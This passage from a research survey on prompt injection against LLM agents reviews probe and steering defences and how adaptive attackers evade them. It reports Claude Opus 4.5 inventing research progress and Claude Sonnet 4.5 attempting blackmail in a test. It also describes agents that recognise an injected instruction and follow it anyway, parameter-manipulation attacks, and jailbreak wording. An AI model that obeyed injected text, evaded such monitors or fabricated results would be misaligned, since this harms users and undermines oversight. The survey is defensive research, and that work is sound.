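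In a system–user conflict, both parties are entitled to give instructions, and the model has to weigh one against the other. By contrast, the model shouldn't weigh the hidden line in the supplier's email at all. Under Guo and colleagues' procedure, the user's request allows every response that contains a summary, and the hidden line allows every response that forwards the contracts. An agent can do both, so one that followed the procedure literally would summarise the email *and* forward the contracts. A ranking alone doesn't protect the user if the user's request doesn't forbid the attack.

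Researchers have closed this gap in two ways. Wallace and colleagues' rule against following any instructions in tool outputs would stop the attack, but it would also stop an agent from working through a to-do list in an email when the user asks it to. Kariyappa and Suh instead add an implicit requirement that every action stay within what higher-ranked parties have authorised. Under their definition, a customer's emailed question about a release date is data when the user asks for a summary, but an instruction when the user asks the agent to reply to new mail.

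A model could therefore resist an injection in two ways. It could represent the injected task but carry out the user's task instead, or it could treat the injected line as data and never represent a second task. Evidence from system–user conflicts is mainly relevant to the first. Training a model to answer as though the injection were absent could produce either, because it rewards only the final answer.

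McCauley and colleagues measured both settings in the same models. Average compliance was 84.6% when users contradicted the system but 69.6% when a tool's output contained an instruction the user hadn't authorised. The two scores were strongly correlated across models (*r* = 0.83), though better overall training could explain this without a common mechanism. There were also large exceptions, such as Grok 4.20, which scored 92.7% against users and 61.2% against tool outputs. The gap was especially wide for formatting rules, which most laboratory conflicts use, with average compliance of 84.5% against users and 49.8% against tool outputs.

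The effect of explicit warnings varied widely between models. Grok resisted 31% of injections when the system prompt had no guidance on trusting tool outputs, and 89% when it included a detailed warning. The warning gives the model a rule that the injected line openly violates, so the injection becomes an ordinary conflict between instructions of different rank. Grok already handled such conflicts well, which may be why the warning helped it. A large Qwen 3 model, which was much weaker in system–user conflicts, resisted about 5% of injections with or without the warning.

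Training results provide some evidence of a link between the two settings. Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini on simple conflicts between instructions, and the examples they print all place the attack in a user message. The model's score rose from 0.44 to 1.00 on OpenAI's internal test of injections against agents, but only from 0.88 to 0.91 on a public benchmark that includes injections. The model may have become better at ranking instructions, or more likely to reject text that resembles an attempt to override earlier instructions.

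Results about formatting may not extend to actions either. In tasks that involved calling a tool or writing a file, Laddha and colleagues found that a developer's policy prevailed less often when it was in the system message than when it was labelled text in a user message, possibly because the system message also contains the tool definitions. The difference ranged from 6 to 49 percentage points and appeared in all 26 model configurations, none of which showed such a drop in formatting tasks. Balp-Straffon's 41 pairs of rules all concern the wording, form or content of an answer, so they don't test how models choose between two tool calls.

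*Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time (2026)* describes both injections and system–user failures as cases where a model gives too much weight to a lower-ranked request. One could test this for injections by taking runs in which the mailbox agent resists the hidden line and steering it away from the higher-ranked instruction just before it chooses a tool. If the agent had formed the task of forwarding the files but the higher-ranked instruction outweighed it, the steering should sometimes make it forward them. If it had never formed the task, the steering should at most spoil the summary. The control would be the same steering on a copy of the email without the hidden line, where the agent has no reason to forward anything.

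## Noticing an injection and being controlled by it

Premise 5 implies that in a real injection, the relative strength of the two task states just before the agent acts should predict whether it will obey the attacker. Most measurements on real injections instead record things such as whether the agent has just read an injected instruction or whether it finds the instruction suspicious. An agent can do both without obeying, so a test of premise 5 has to distinguish reading, suspicion and obedience.

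### Four events in one mailbox

- *Presence*: the supplier's email contains the hidden line.
- *Exposure*: the mail tool returns that email, so the line enters the model's context.
- *Recognition*: the model registers that the line is suspicious, either in its written reasoning or only in its activations.
- *Breach*: the agent forwards the contract files.

Each event can occur without the next. If the agent finds the delivery date in the subject line and never opens the email, the injection is present but the model isn't exposed to it. If the agent reads the email but treats the hidden line as ordinary clutter, the model is exposed to the injection but doesn't recognize it. If the agent notes that somebody has planted an instruction and still writes the summary the user asked for, the model has recognized the injection and no breach has occurred.

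A breach doesn't require recognition either. Of the first three events, it requires only presence and exposure. An agent that takes the line for a normal request will forward the files, and another may call the line suspicious and forward them anyway.

Many tests put the injection directly in the model's prompt, so the model always sees it, but in agent benchmarks the agent often never encounters it. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, collected about 61,000 runs of Qwen3-8B on attacked AgentDojo tasks, and the agent encountered the injection in 56% of them. The attack succeeded in 24% of the runs where the agent encountered the injection, which is less than 14% of all runs. Calculating the success rate over all runs would therefore make the model look much more resistant than it is.

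### Detecting exposure

Dong and colleagues trained linear probes to detect exposure to an injection in eight open models with 2 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters. They labelled a turn positive if the latest tool output contained one, whatever the agent did next, and recorded the residual stream just before the model began to write. They trained each probe on eight combinations of application, attack template and system prompt, then tested it on 16 combinations in which all three were new. The AUROC was between 0.934 and 0.979, although they used the test set to pick each model's best layer.

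The scores don't show how much of the signal comes from the injection. The negative cases were other turns, so position in the conversation and text length could still raise the scores, as they did in Kale and Vishwanath's test. Using new applications and templates removes only some shortcuts.

The probes also worked on the base versions of two Qwen models, with AUROCs of 0.964 and 0.945. Dong and colleagues conclude that models acquire this knowledge in pre-training and that later training fails to connect it to safe behaviour. But if the probes rely partly on position and length, they would find those cues in a base model too. PIShield, by contrast, failed at every layer of the base Llama model that Zou and colleagues tested.

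Probes trained to predict whether the attack would eventually succeed had an AUROC of 0.825 to 0.891 on Qwen3-8B, compared with 0.959 to 0.976 for probes trained to detect exposure. The model's state is a better guide to what it has just read than to what it will eventually do. Some of this gap is unavoidable because the agent still has reasoning to write and may have several turns left.

### Stating the risk and acting anyway

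Dong and colleagues examined what Qwen3-8B did in 634 turns where it had just read an injection and the probe had flagged it. The turns came from especially difficult attacks in the banking and travel applications. GPT-5.4 classified each turn based on Qwen3-8B's reasoning and next tool call.

- In 47.0% of turns, the model recognised the risk but its action was not an effective defence.
- In 30.9%, the reasoning didn't mention the risk. This includes 26 turns with no reasoning at all.
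- In 22.1%, the model judged the instruction unsafe and acted accordingly.

The researchers call this a knowledge–action gap. The 47.0% describes single turns and includes actions that only prepare for the attacker's goal, and an agent can recover later, so it is not a breach rate. As a predictor that the attack would ultimately fail, a defensive turn had 92.9% precision and 47.8% recall. If both figures count turns, about 272 of the 634 flagged turns came from runs where the attack failed, and the agent had not defended itself in about 142 of those turns.

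The classification is also uncertain because GPT-5.4 was given neither the user's request nor the injected text, so it had to infer from the reasoning whose goal an action served. And "recognition" included noticing a conflict with the original task, which is weaker than identifying an attack.

The researchers then tried to make the models resist detected injections. When the probe flagged an injection, they started the model's reasoning with a few sentences stating that the tool output might contain an injected task and that the model must return to the user's request. This lowered the success rate of difficult attacks from 47.2% to 2.9% for Qwen3-8B and from 34.6% to zero for Qwen3.5-27B.

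This shows that explicit reasoning can change the outcome, but not that the model's own exposure signal was already usable. Adding the same sentences at every turn, without consulting the probe, lowered the rate for Qwen3-8B almost as much, to 3.6%. The probe reduced the disruption to ordinary work. The model completed 69% of clean tasks with the probe and 54% when the sentences were added at every turn. Besides stating a risk, the added sentences direct the model back to the user's task, which would strengthen the trusted state if the competition account is right.

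In one of the remaining failures, the model combined both tasks in a single action. The user had asked for a well-rated French restaurant in Paris that was open on Sunday. After the added warning, the model restated this request, compared the restaurants and chose one. It then emailed the recommendation to an outside address under the subject "All messages with Travel Agency". The address and subject evidently came from the injection, while the body came from the user's task. A model can therefore represent the user's task accurately right up to the tool call and still cause a security breach.

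### Recognition that never reaches the page

A model may also recognise an injection without writing about it. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) introduces the Jacobian lens to find the words that an internal state makes a model likely to say, immediately or later.

A small change to the residual stream *h*_ℓ at layer ℓ and position *t* affects the final layer at that position and every later one. For small changes the effect is roughly linear, so a matrix of derivatives, called a Jacobian, can describe it. The researchers averaged this matrix over positions and 1,000 ordinary prompts:

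*J*_ℓ = average of ∂*h*_final,*t*′ / ∂*h*_ℓ,*t*, for all *t*′ ≥ *t*.

Multiplying an activation by *J*_ℓ converts it to the form the final layer uses, and the model's output step then gives every token a score. Because *J*_ℓ is an average of Jacobians over many prompts, it captures what the activation tends to make the model say across contexts, rather than how the model uses it in a single context.

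In one safety audit, Claude Opus 4.5 searched for recent interpretability research, and the auditor returned fabricated results alleging that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team and deployed unsafe models. Opus 4.5 ignored these results in its answer and invented some research progress. At a position inside the fabricated text, the lens's top words included "fake", "injection", "fraud" and "poison", but the answer didn't mention that the results might be fake.

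Gurnee and colleagues say that this recognition led the model to leave the results out, but they describe no intervention that tests this claim. They ran such a test in another scenario, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 could blackmail an executive. Removing the directions for words such as "fake" and "scenario" raised blackmail attempts from 0 to 13 in 180 runs. The equivalent test here would be to remove the directions for "fake" and "injection" while Opus 4.5 reads the search results.

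The example is also an odd case of prompt injection because the search results, as described, contained false claims but no instruction to carry out. The model may have recognised an injection where, strictly speaking, there was none, so the example can't show what happens to an injected task once a model has recognised it.

### Training a detector on breaches

Qin and colleagues studied six models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. They trained one probe to distinguish clean inputs from attacked ones, and another to distinguish successful attacks from failed ones. Both probes used how each attention head split its attention between the instruction and the data.

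The presence probe detected injections with an AUROC of 1.000, but the same score predicted which attacks would succeed with an AUROC of 0.707. On this second task, the probe trained on breaches averaged 0.953 across the six models and four text tasks, including translation and summarisation. Attention before the model starts writing therefore contains much more information about whether an attack will succeed than a presence detector uses.

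Some of that information may be about the prompt template. The researchers used six templates, from a plain instruction to versions that repeat the task after the data and add explicit safety rules. On sentiment classification with Qwen3-8B, the attack success rates for the six templates were 36%, 53%, 9%, 10%, 0% and 0%. If the test pools all six, a score that only identified the template would reach an AUROC of about 0.85. The breach probe averaged 0.982 on this task, so it probably captures more than the template. Comparing successful and failed attacks within a single template would be a fairer test.

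The template results are useful evidence because the developer's trusted instruction varies while the types of attack stay the same. Breaches fell from about half of attempts to none, although the presence detector flagged every attack under every template. The attacks' success therefore depended heavily on the developer's instruction, as we would expect if two tasks compete. But the same results could arise without competition if explicit safety rules stop the model from treating the injected line as a task at all.

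Qin and colleagues argue that models detect injections and obey them through largely different attention heads. In Qwen3-8B, their probe for the presence of an injection used about 10 heads per task, their probe for whether the model obeyed it used 100 to 300, and the two probes' weights were nearly perpendicular. The difference in number is partly due to the method, because the penalty on extra heads was 60 times stronger for the presence probe. Probes that share few heads will also have nearly perpendicular weights automatically. When several heads carry the same information, a sparse probe may use only one of them, so the selected heads don't show the whole mechanism.

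Distinguishing between noticing an injection and being controlled by it helps developers prevent needless refusals. With the plainest template, 322 of 500 attacks on the sentiment task failed without any defence. A presence detector would block all 322. Using both probes blocked only 12% of these failed attacks, and 1.6% of all attacks got through and succeeded. But when attackers with access to the breach probe's scores optimised their text against it, 24% of attacks both passed the defence and succeeded.

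### Five methods, sorted by outcome

Gupta and Tembey tested whether methods built for other purposes respond differently to successful and failed attacks. They gave each of two models 2,000 prompts with injections and 1,000 harmless prompts in the same layout. The attacks succeeded 800 times against Qwen3.6 35B and 569 times against Gemma 4 26B. The table gives each method's AUROC for separating successful or failed attacks from the harmless prompts.

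| Method | Qwen, successful | Qwen, failed | Gemma, successful | Gemma, failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention Tracker | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
| Exposure probe | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.855 | 0.615 |
| Role probe | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
| Jacobian lens | 0.753 | 0.850 | 0.519 | 0.788 |
| PIShield | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |

On both models, Attention Tracker, the exposure probe and the role probe responded more to successful attacks than to failed ones, while PIShield and the Jacobian lens did the opposite. Gupta and Tembey suggest that the first three measure how much untrusted text influences the answer, and that the other two measure the model's recognition of the injection, which can help it refuse.

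The table doesn't directly compare successful attacks with failed ones, but we can estimate the comparison by assuming that each group's scores follow a bell curve of the same width. On Qwen, Attention Tracker would then score a random successful attack higher than a random failed one about 87% of the time. PIShield would do so only 18% of the time, so a higher PIShield score would be evidence that the attack had failed.

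A simpler explanation for PIShield's pattern is that blatant attacks are easy to detect and easy to refuse. One failed attack in the set was an instruction to ignore all rules, enter an "unrestricted expert mode" and explain how to bypass safety filters. A model could refuse this because the request is harmful, without resolving a conflict between the attacker's task and the user's. Separating the effect of wording from the effect of recognition would require attacks with the same text but different outcomes.

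The choice of attacks could also affect the results. Gupta and Tembey rewrote some failed attacks, adding a directive to treat the embedded instruction as authoritative, and replaced the originals with the rewritten versions that succeeded. These versions make up 41% of the successful attacks on Gemma, so a detector sensitive to that directive would find successful attacks easier to detect. They make up only 7% on Qwen, where the two groups of methods still split the same way, so the replacements probably don't explain the whole pattern.

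The comparison has other limits. The researchers work at the security company Operant AI, and they tested only two mid-sized models, with reasoning switched off. They also adapted the methods, for example by including some tokens from the answer in the lens, by which point the outcome might already have been visible. Attention Tracker's low scores on failed attacks may also be specific to this material, because it detected attacks perfectly in the simpler text tasks that Qin and colleagues used.

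### Why a strong trace can belong to a failed attack

These results show that we can't judge which task won from the size of an injection's internal trace. They are still consistent with competition, because its outcome also depends on the trusted task's strength. Suppose the log-odds of a breach are the injected task's strength minus the trusted task's strength. An injected task with strength 5 would then cause a breach 12% of the time against a trusted task with strength 7. An injected task with strength 3 would leave a weaker trace but cause a breach 88% of the time against a trusted task with strength 1.

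The trace may also be something other than a task state, such as a signal that the text is an attack. That signal could become stronger as the attack becomes less likely to succeed, in which case adding it to the injected task's strength would predict the wrong outcome. Premise 5 requires separate measurements of the two tasks, and none of these detectors provides them.

### When the outcome is settled

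Timing creates another problem, because a reasoning model may write hundreds of tokens between reading an injection and acting. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Window Is in the Reasoning*, replayed AgentDojo runs up to the point where the agent first read the injection, then let it continue several times from exactly that point. If *p*(*s*) is the chance of a breach from starting point *s*, and *y* is the overall breach rate, the share of the variation in outcomes already fixed at reading is

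*V* = variance of *p*(*s*) / [*y*(1 − *y*)].

If two emails are equally common, and one always causes a breach while the other never does, *V* is 1. If one causes a breach 90% of the time and the other 10%, the variance of *p*(*s*) is 0.16 and *y*(1 − *y*) is 0.25, so *V* is 0.64. For Qwen3-8B, *V* was 0.91 with reasoning switched off and 0.62 with it on. In the banking application, the first 30% of the reasoning accounted for 36% of the variation that remained after the model had read its input, and the first 70% accounted for 62%.

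A probe that reads the activations before the reasoning starts can't predict the part of the outcome that is settled later. This probably contributed to the lower scores of the probes that Dong and colleagues trained on attack success. It also makes labels from a single run unreliable. Jia and colleagues found that, for agents that reason, a second run of the same task disagreed with the first up to 35% of the time. Reasoning lowered the attack success rate for Qwen3 but raised it for Gemini 2.5 Flash and a Llama-based Nemotron model.

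There is a similar delay between noticing and control across the layers of a single pass. In Qwen3-4B, Wen and colleagues used probes to distinguish direct attacks from ordinary questions with at least 80% accuracy at every layer, though at the first layer a probe may detect little more than the words. They also took the average internal state from runs that resisted the attack and inserted it into runs that complied. This had little effect through layer 18 of 36 and worked best at layer 24.

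They then used prompts that each led sometimes to compliance and sometimes to resistance, so the wording did not differ between the two outcomes. At layer 24, the same insertion raised the chance of resistance from 57% to 93%, while inserting the average complying state left it almost unchanged, at 54%. But for injections inside retrieved documents, replacing the state worked no better than inserting a random vector. Wen and colleagues think the variety of topics diluted the average.

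A signal can predict the outcome at a layer where changing it seems to do nothing. Yu and colleagues applied their source-role direction, without retraining, to 96 hijacked and 96 resisted AgentDojo runs. At layer 12, it separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.817. In their controlled tests, swapping the component along this direction at that depth had not changed the choice of tool. These results are a reason not to treat a good predictor as the cause of a breach, though they come from different tasks and so don't directly contradict each other.

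The replay method tests premise 5 more cleanly. A researcher could select starting points from which the mailbox agent sometimes forwards the files and sometimes doesn't, and measure the strengths of "summarise" and "forward" after the reasoning, just before each tool call. All runs from a given starting point share the same email, user request and template, so if the runs where "forward" is stronger are the ones that end in a breach, the wording of the attack can't explain the difference. Swapping the two strengths in those runs would then show whether they determine the outcome or only reflect a decision the model has already written into its reasoning.

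## Changing activations or attention while the model runs

If the relative strength of two task states decides whether the mailbox agent forwards the files, a developer should be able to prevent the breach by changing those states while the model runs. Several groups have built defences of this kind. These defences don't change the model's weights, but they need access to its internals, so a company that runs the model itself can use them and a customer who reaches a closed model over the internet can't. Their usefulness also depends on whether they stop attacks their designers didn't plan for, whether the agent can still do its work, and whether they hold up against attackers who know about them.

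### One direction for two tasks

*Do Large Language Models Encode Instruction Overwrites?* comes closest to testing the corollary directly. The researchers trained linear probes at each layer to tell whether a model was executing its original task or an injected one. The signal generalised across models, attack templates and attackers' requests, and to existing benchmarks such as StruQ. They then derived a one-dimensional steering vector that made models follow the original instruction more often under attack and significantly reduced successful injections, while preserving general instruction-following. The abstract gives no figures and doesn't mention attackers who know the vector, so it is unclear how large the effect is or whether it would hold against them.

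If the vector works for as many different requests as the signal does, it can't be acting specifically on the state for "forward the files", because forwarding and deleting should have different task vectors. It would have to change something that injected tasks share, such as how the model represents their conflict with an earlier instruction. That would still be a defence, but it would act on what decides the competition rather than on the competing states.

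*ARGUS* (2025) applies a similar method to multimodal models. The researchers made two versions of each attacked prompt, one ending with the answer to the user's task and the other with the answer to the attacker's. They trained a probe to distinguish the two versions from activations at the last token, then used the probe's weights as the steering direction. Because these activations came from after the answer, the probe may have learned to recognise answers instead of an earlier decision about whom to follow.

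### Boosting the request and damping the email

Attention biasing changes how much the heads copy from each piece of text. It adds a number *b*ⱼ to a token's score before the softmax:

*a*ⱼ = exp(*s*ⱼ + *b*ⱼ) / Σₘ exp(*s*ₘ + *b*ₘ).

A positive bias increases attention to the user's request, and a negative bias reduces attention to the email. Adding *b* to a score has the same effect as multiplying the token's weight by *e*^*b* and then rescaling all the weights to add up to 1.

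Suppose the email holds 40% of a head's attention and a developer subtracts 2 from the score of each of its tokens. The email's new share is

0.4*e*⁻² / (0.4*e*⁻² + 0.6) = 0.054 / 0.654 ≈ 8%.

Boosting the request's scores also lowers the email's share of attention, because all the shares add up to a fixed total. If the request holds 10% and the developer adds 2 to its scores instead, its share rises to 45% and the email's falls from 40% to 24%, though the email's scores stay the same.

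InstABoost, which Guardieiro and colleagues introduced in 2025, increases every head's attention to the instructions. According to *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, it improves on plain prompting but doesn't by itself ensure that the model follows the higher-ranked of two conflicting instructions. That paper's four-step method, V-Steer, edits the value vectors that the heads copy and leaves the attention weights unchanged.

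1. Run the model on the prompt once and note the most likely first word of its answer.
2. For each head, calculate how much the higher-ranked and lower-ranked instructions each contribute directly to that word's score.
3. In heads where the lower-ranked instruction contributes more, multiply its value vectors by 0.25 and those of the higher-ranked instruction by 3.5.
4. Generate the answer with the edited values.

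Scaling a token's value vector changes only that token's contribution to the head's output. The model also stores the edited values and reuses them for every word it generates. V-Steer therefore slowed generation by about 1%, while a version that edited attention weights made it 2.4 times slower.

The researchers tested V-Steer on Geng and colleagues' conflicts between system and user rules. In one set-up, V-Steer raised the share of answers in which Llama 3.1 70B followed the system's rule from 4.9% to 92.0%. Telling the model that it must always follow that rule achieved only 31.7%. Across models and set-ups, the share was 70% to 92% with V-Steer and 58% to 79% with edited attention weights.

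Zeng found that a steering vector could strengthen one kind of output regardless of which role asked for it. V-Steer avoids this problem because its edits apply to particular stretches of text. The researchers could even use it to favour an intern's rule over a chief executive's. In Llama 3.1 8B, edits favouring the junior person reduced compliance with the senior person's rule from 42% to 15%.

Boosting the whole system message in Llama 3.1 8B, without changing the user's message, also raised compliance with the system's rule, from 6.8% to 42.5%. This is good evidence that the two instructions compete, since the user's instruction kept its full strength. Damping the user's message as well raised compliance to 82.9%.

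V-Steer lowers benchmark scores even without an attack. When the system and user instructions agreed, scores on a broader benchmark fell by 2 points on average, but by about 8 in two safety categories. Editing whole messages lowered accuracy on MMLU, a set of exam questions, from 66.1% to 57.6%. With weaker damping, accuracy fell only to 64.2%, but compliance with the system's rule in conflicts was 60.6%.

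For prompt injection, the main difficulty is finding the text to damp. In these conflicts, V-Steer's precise version finds the opposing rules by matching known phrases. But an attacker chooses the words of the hidden line, so a developer would probably have to damp the whole email. V-Steer also chooses heads based on the first word of the answer, which may not help if the agent starts its reasoning with the same word whichever task it later performs. Russinovich points out that the researchers also didn't test V-Steer on agents against attackers who know about it.

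### Reading an email without obeying it

An agent has to read the supplier's email closely to summarise it. Suppose the email gets 40% of the attention, with 30% on the delivery dates and 10% on the hidden line. Damping the email uniformly to 8% leaves about 6% on the dates and 2% on the hidden line. This weakens the attack, but it also weakens the information the user asked for, and the hidden line still gets a quarter of the attention on the email. Uniform damping could also suppress the heads that helped a model report injected text in Shilov and colleagues' experiments.

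Russinovich's defence, CounterSteer, tries to change how the model treats the text instead of how much of it the model reads. Its direction *d* comes from the contrast, described earlier, between injections the model followed and those it resisted. While the model reads a tool's output, CounterSteer subtracts a multiple of *d* from every token's state at three layers and restores the original length:

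*h*′ = ‖*h*‖ × (*h* − α*d*) / ‖*h* − α*d*‖.

The edit is always on, so an attacker has no detector to evade. It doesn't directly change the user's request or anything the agent writes.

On AgentDojo, CounterSteer reduced the attack success rate from 47.5% to 7.9% for gpt-oss-20b and from 48.9% to 7.2% for Qwen3-30B. Both models kept about 94% of their usual success on clean tasks. The three other models kept 93% to 100% of theirs, with attack success rates between 0.6% and 5.6%. Russinovich also replayed 2,018 attack texts that had worked in an earlier public competition. They succeeded in 128 of 2,052 runs on the undefended gpt-oss-20b and in none with CounterSteer. The AgentDojo attacks that still succeeded on gpt-oss-20b with CounterSteer all came from tasks in which the user had told the agent to follow instructions in the retrieved content.

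Summaries can get worse even when the task completion rate is high. When gpt-oss-20b summarised webpages with CounterSteer, Russinovich read the results and confirmed that some facts were missing. A judging model rated these summaries about 7 to 9 percentage points below those produced with other defences that alter the context. In another test, he put whole exam questions inside the steered text. Arithmetic accuracy didn't change, but multiple-choice accuracy fell by 10.8 points and compliance with formatting instructions fell by 15.2. The drop in compliance may partly be an intended effect of the defence, since those instructions were in text that the model is supposed to read but not obey.

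Penman (2026), in *Semantic Overlays*, trained the edit instead of using a fixed vector. At every layer except the first, a small network reads the state of each token in the untrusted text and adds a correction:

*h*′ = *h* + *g*(*h*).

Because the correction depends on *h*, it can vary with what the token already represents. Penman trained these networks on passages with planted instructions. The target was the answer that the same model gave without the instruction. Some training examples also asked the model to copy the passage exactly. The model's weights stayed frozen, and the networks add 49 million parameters to its 9 billion.

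On AgentDojo, this overlay reduced attack success for Qwen3.5-9B from 12.8% to zero, and performance on clean tasks stayed within a point of the original. The training data contained no AgentDojo attacks. The model also quoted all 500 test passages exactly, and its reading comprehension score was 48.4, versus 48.8 without the overlay. A model can therefore read a passage accurately while treating the instructions in it as content.

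Trained but fixed vectors did nearly as well as the overlay on several benchmarks. Among human-written attacks that try to override an access-control prompt, 13.1% succeeded against the fixed vectors, compared with 6.4% against the overlay and 35.3% without a defence. Much of the protection therefore seems to come from editing the right tokens, and a smaller part from adapting the edit to their content.

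CounterSteer and the overlay edit the email's tokens before the agent chooses an action. This may prevent the second task from forming, leaving no competition to resolve. Their success shows that changing activations can protect an agent, but it is weaker evidence for task competition than V-Steer's result, which came from boosting only the trusted instruction.

### When the attacker changes a fact

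Some attacks give the agent false information about the trusted task instead of adding a second task. If the user asks the agent to reply to the supplier, an attacker can plant a claim that the supplier's address has changed. The agent then performs the trusted task but sends the reply to the attacker's address, so strengthening that task doesn't help.

Russinovich calls this *parameter manipulation*, and it is CounterSteer's main weakness. When he tried many wordings of each attack on gpt-oss-20b, at least one wording made the agent call the attacker's chosen tool in 3 of 18 cases, and at least one changed a value in a legitimate call in 13 of 18.

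Probes on the injected text couldn't predict whether the agent would adopt the false value (AUROC 0.53), but probes at the point where the agent wrote the value reached 0.82 to 0.90. The agent typically quoted the false statement in its reasoning before using it, so by then the statement was part of the agent's own text. Steering the agent as it wrote had no detectable effect.

### When a random change works too

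A successful intervention doesn't necessarily restore the original task. *Selection-Aware Diagnostics for Chain-of-Thought Answer Hijacking* (Tai, 2026) studied arithmetic problems that a model solved correctly until misleading text in the prompt changed its answer. As the model produced the first token of its answer, Tai replaced the last token's state at one layer with the state from a clean run of the same problem, a random vector with a similar spread of values, or a vector of zeros. The table shows how often the right answer came back, with 100 problems in each row.

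| Model and misleading text | Clean state | Random vector | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, misleading riddle | 45% | 42% | 31% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, misleading riddle | 40% | 42% | 20% |
| Llama 3 8B, examples with wrong answers | 70% | 52% | 52% |

With the riddles, a random vector worked about as well as the clean state. Tai interprets this as a sign that the misleading text's influence is fragile because it passes through a narrow band of layers, where almost any sufficiently large disturbance can break it. With the wrong examples, the clean state worked better than random vectors, which still repaired about half of the answers. Tai presents the method as a diagnostic, not a defence, and results from wrong sums may not carry over to hijacked agents.

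Steering defences need to beat random vectors of the same size, because Zeng found that random directions also increased compliance in system–user conflicts. CounterSteer beat a matched random vector in one test on gpt-oss-20b, where 2.6% of attacks succeeded with its fitted vector and 19.1% with the random one. But Russinovich drew only six random vectors, too few for conventional statistical significance. On AgentDojo, two of them reduced the agent's useful work more than the fitted vector did, which suggests that much of the loss under CounterSteer comes from disturbing the activations at all.

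### Probes that trigger a slower check

A developer can also leave the activations unchanged and use a probe to choose which tool outputs go to a slower check, though this causes some false alarms. Kale and Vishwanath report that, for other risks, putting probes in front of larger classifiers has cut costs more than tenfold.

Kale and Vishwanath also report that Anthropic runs injection probes on tool outputs across many of its products. Anthropic confirms this for the auto mode of its coding agent, Claude Code, in which classifiers handle many of the approvals a person would otherwise give. A "prompt-injection probe" scans files, webpages and other tool outputs before they enter the agent's context. If something looks suspicious, the probe adds a warning to distrust the content and keep to the user's request, according to the rest of Anthropic's passage as reproduced by the security blog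 mbgsec (2026). A separate classifier checks the agent's actions before they run.

It's unclear from the word "probe" alone whether this detector reads activations. Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers* describes a related system against jailbreaks that does. A probe on Claude's internal activations screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a more powerful classifier. The whole system adds about 1% to computing costs.

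How a defence responds to a suspected injection affects how well the agent performs its normal tasks. In Russinovich's tests on gpt-oss-20b, PIGuard, a text filter that removes suspicious content, reduced attack success on AgentDojo to 1.1%, but the agent kept only 58% of its usual success on clean tasks. He also rebuilt Dong and colleagues' defence, in which a probe triggers a written warning at the start of the model's reasoning. On gpt-oss-20b, this defence reduced attack success to 6.2% and kept 78% of clean performance. On Qwen3-30B, 10.0% of attacks succeeded, with no loss of clean performance. When attackers adapted their text, the probe often fired and the warning appeared, but the model followed the injection anyway.

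### Attackers who know the defence

Russinovich and Penman both tested their defences against attackers who could adapt to them. The table includes Russinovich's version of the probe-triggered warning.

| Defence and model | What the attacker does | Success without defence | Success with defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| CounterSteer, gpt-oss-20b | Rewrites each attack over six rounds | 67% | 18% |
| CounterSteer, Qwen3-30B | Rewrites each attack over six rounds | 73% | 19% |
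| Triggered warning, gpt-oss-20b | Rewrites each attack over six rounds | 67% | 14% |
| CounterSteer, gpt-oss-20b | Optimises text using the weights and the exact vector | 42% | 4% |
| Overlay, Qwen3.5-9B | Uses another model to rewrite the attack | 97% | 11% |
| Overlay, Qwen3.5-9B | Optimises text using the weights | Not reported | 72% |

The tasks and the attackers' budgets differ, so these figures can't be used to rank the defences. But they show that a near-zero attack success rate on a fixed benchmark can be misleading. The overlay's 72% rate comes from 50 items of a benchmark on which ordinary attacks had succeeded 0.5% of the time. After Penman trained the overlay further against optimised attacks, the rate fell from 72% to 14%.

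Most of the attacks that beat CounterSteer didn't need rewriting. The starting attacks succeeded 14.7% of the time on gpt-oss-20b, and six rounds of rewriting raised this only to 17.5%. In the banking tasks, the attack that worked was a false item on a bill the user had asked the agent to pay. Russinovich didn't test more than six rounds, and he notes that attackers with larger budgets routinely break injection defences.

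Kale and Vishwanath cite work by Bailey and colleagues (2026) in which inputs optimised against activation probes also evaded them, but didn't test their own probes against such inputs.

Anthropic lists probes, classifiers and training among the measures that shape what an agent tends to do but don't limit what it can do. It therefore also restricts what agents can access, for example by keeping credentials out of the environment where an agent runs. If the mailbox agent can't send files to outside addresses, it can't forward the contracts there even if it follows the injected instructions.

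## Marking the source of text through training and architecture

The program that runs the mailbox agent can identify exactly which tokens came from the mail tool. It conveys this to the model through a few marker tokens, but Ye and colleagues found that writing style can outweigh them. A developer who can retrain the model has other ways to convey the source of text. If premise 4 is right, a stronger source signal should favour the trusted task without any steering while the agent runs.

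### Measuring the separation of instructions and data

Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions from Data?*, define separation by placing the same extra instruction in two positions. Let *s* be the task, *d* the data, *x* the extra instruction, and *g*(instructions, data) the model's distribution over outputs. Then

separation = average of *D*[*g*(*s*, *x* + *d*), *g*(*s* + *x*, *d*)],

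where *D* measures how much two distributions differ. A model that just joined its two inputs together would score zero.

Nobody can compute this over all possible outputs, so the researchers look for a witness, a word that is very unlikely to appear unless the model carries out *x*. In one example, the task is to classify the sentiment of a text about a product launch, and the extra instruction asks for the name of a group of crows. If the answer contains "murder", the model has answered the question. The SEP dataset has 9,160 such cases and gives two scores:

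- *Utility* is the share of cases where the witness appears when *x* is among the instructions.
- *Empirical separation* is the share of those same cases where the witness is absent when *x* is in the data.

Suppose a model follows 800 of 1,000 extra instructions when they appear where instructions belong, and ignores 600 of those 800 when they appear in the data instead. Its utility is 80% and its separation is 75%. A model that followed only 10 where instructions belong and none in the data would have perfect separation but a utility of 1%, so neither score means much alone.

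Nine models scored between 13% and 73% on separation. Better prompts raised GPT-4's score from 21% to 95%, although GPT-4 had also helped write the dataset. Fine-tuning seven open models raised their average separation from 37.5% to 95.5% but lowered their average utility from 67.8% to 50.0%.

A model can show low separation without the trusted task losing a competition. In the crows example, GPT-4 classified the sentiment correctly and also named the crows. Zverev and colleagues suspect that larger models often separate less well because they are better at doing two tasks at once, as in the mixed prompts that Xiong and colleagues studied.

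### Training on examples alone

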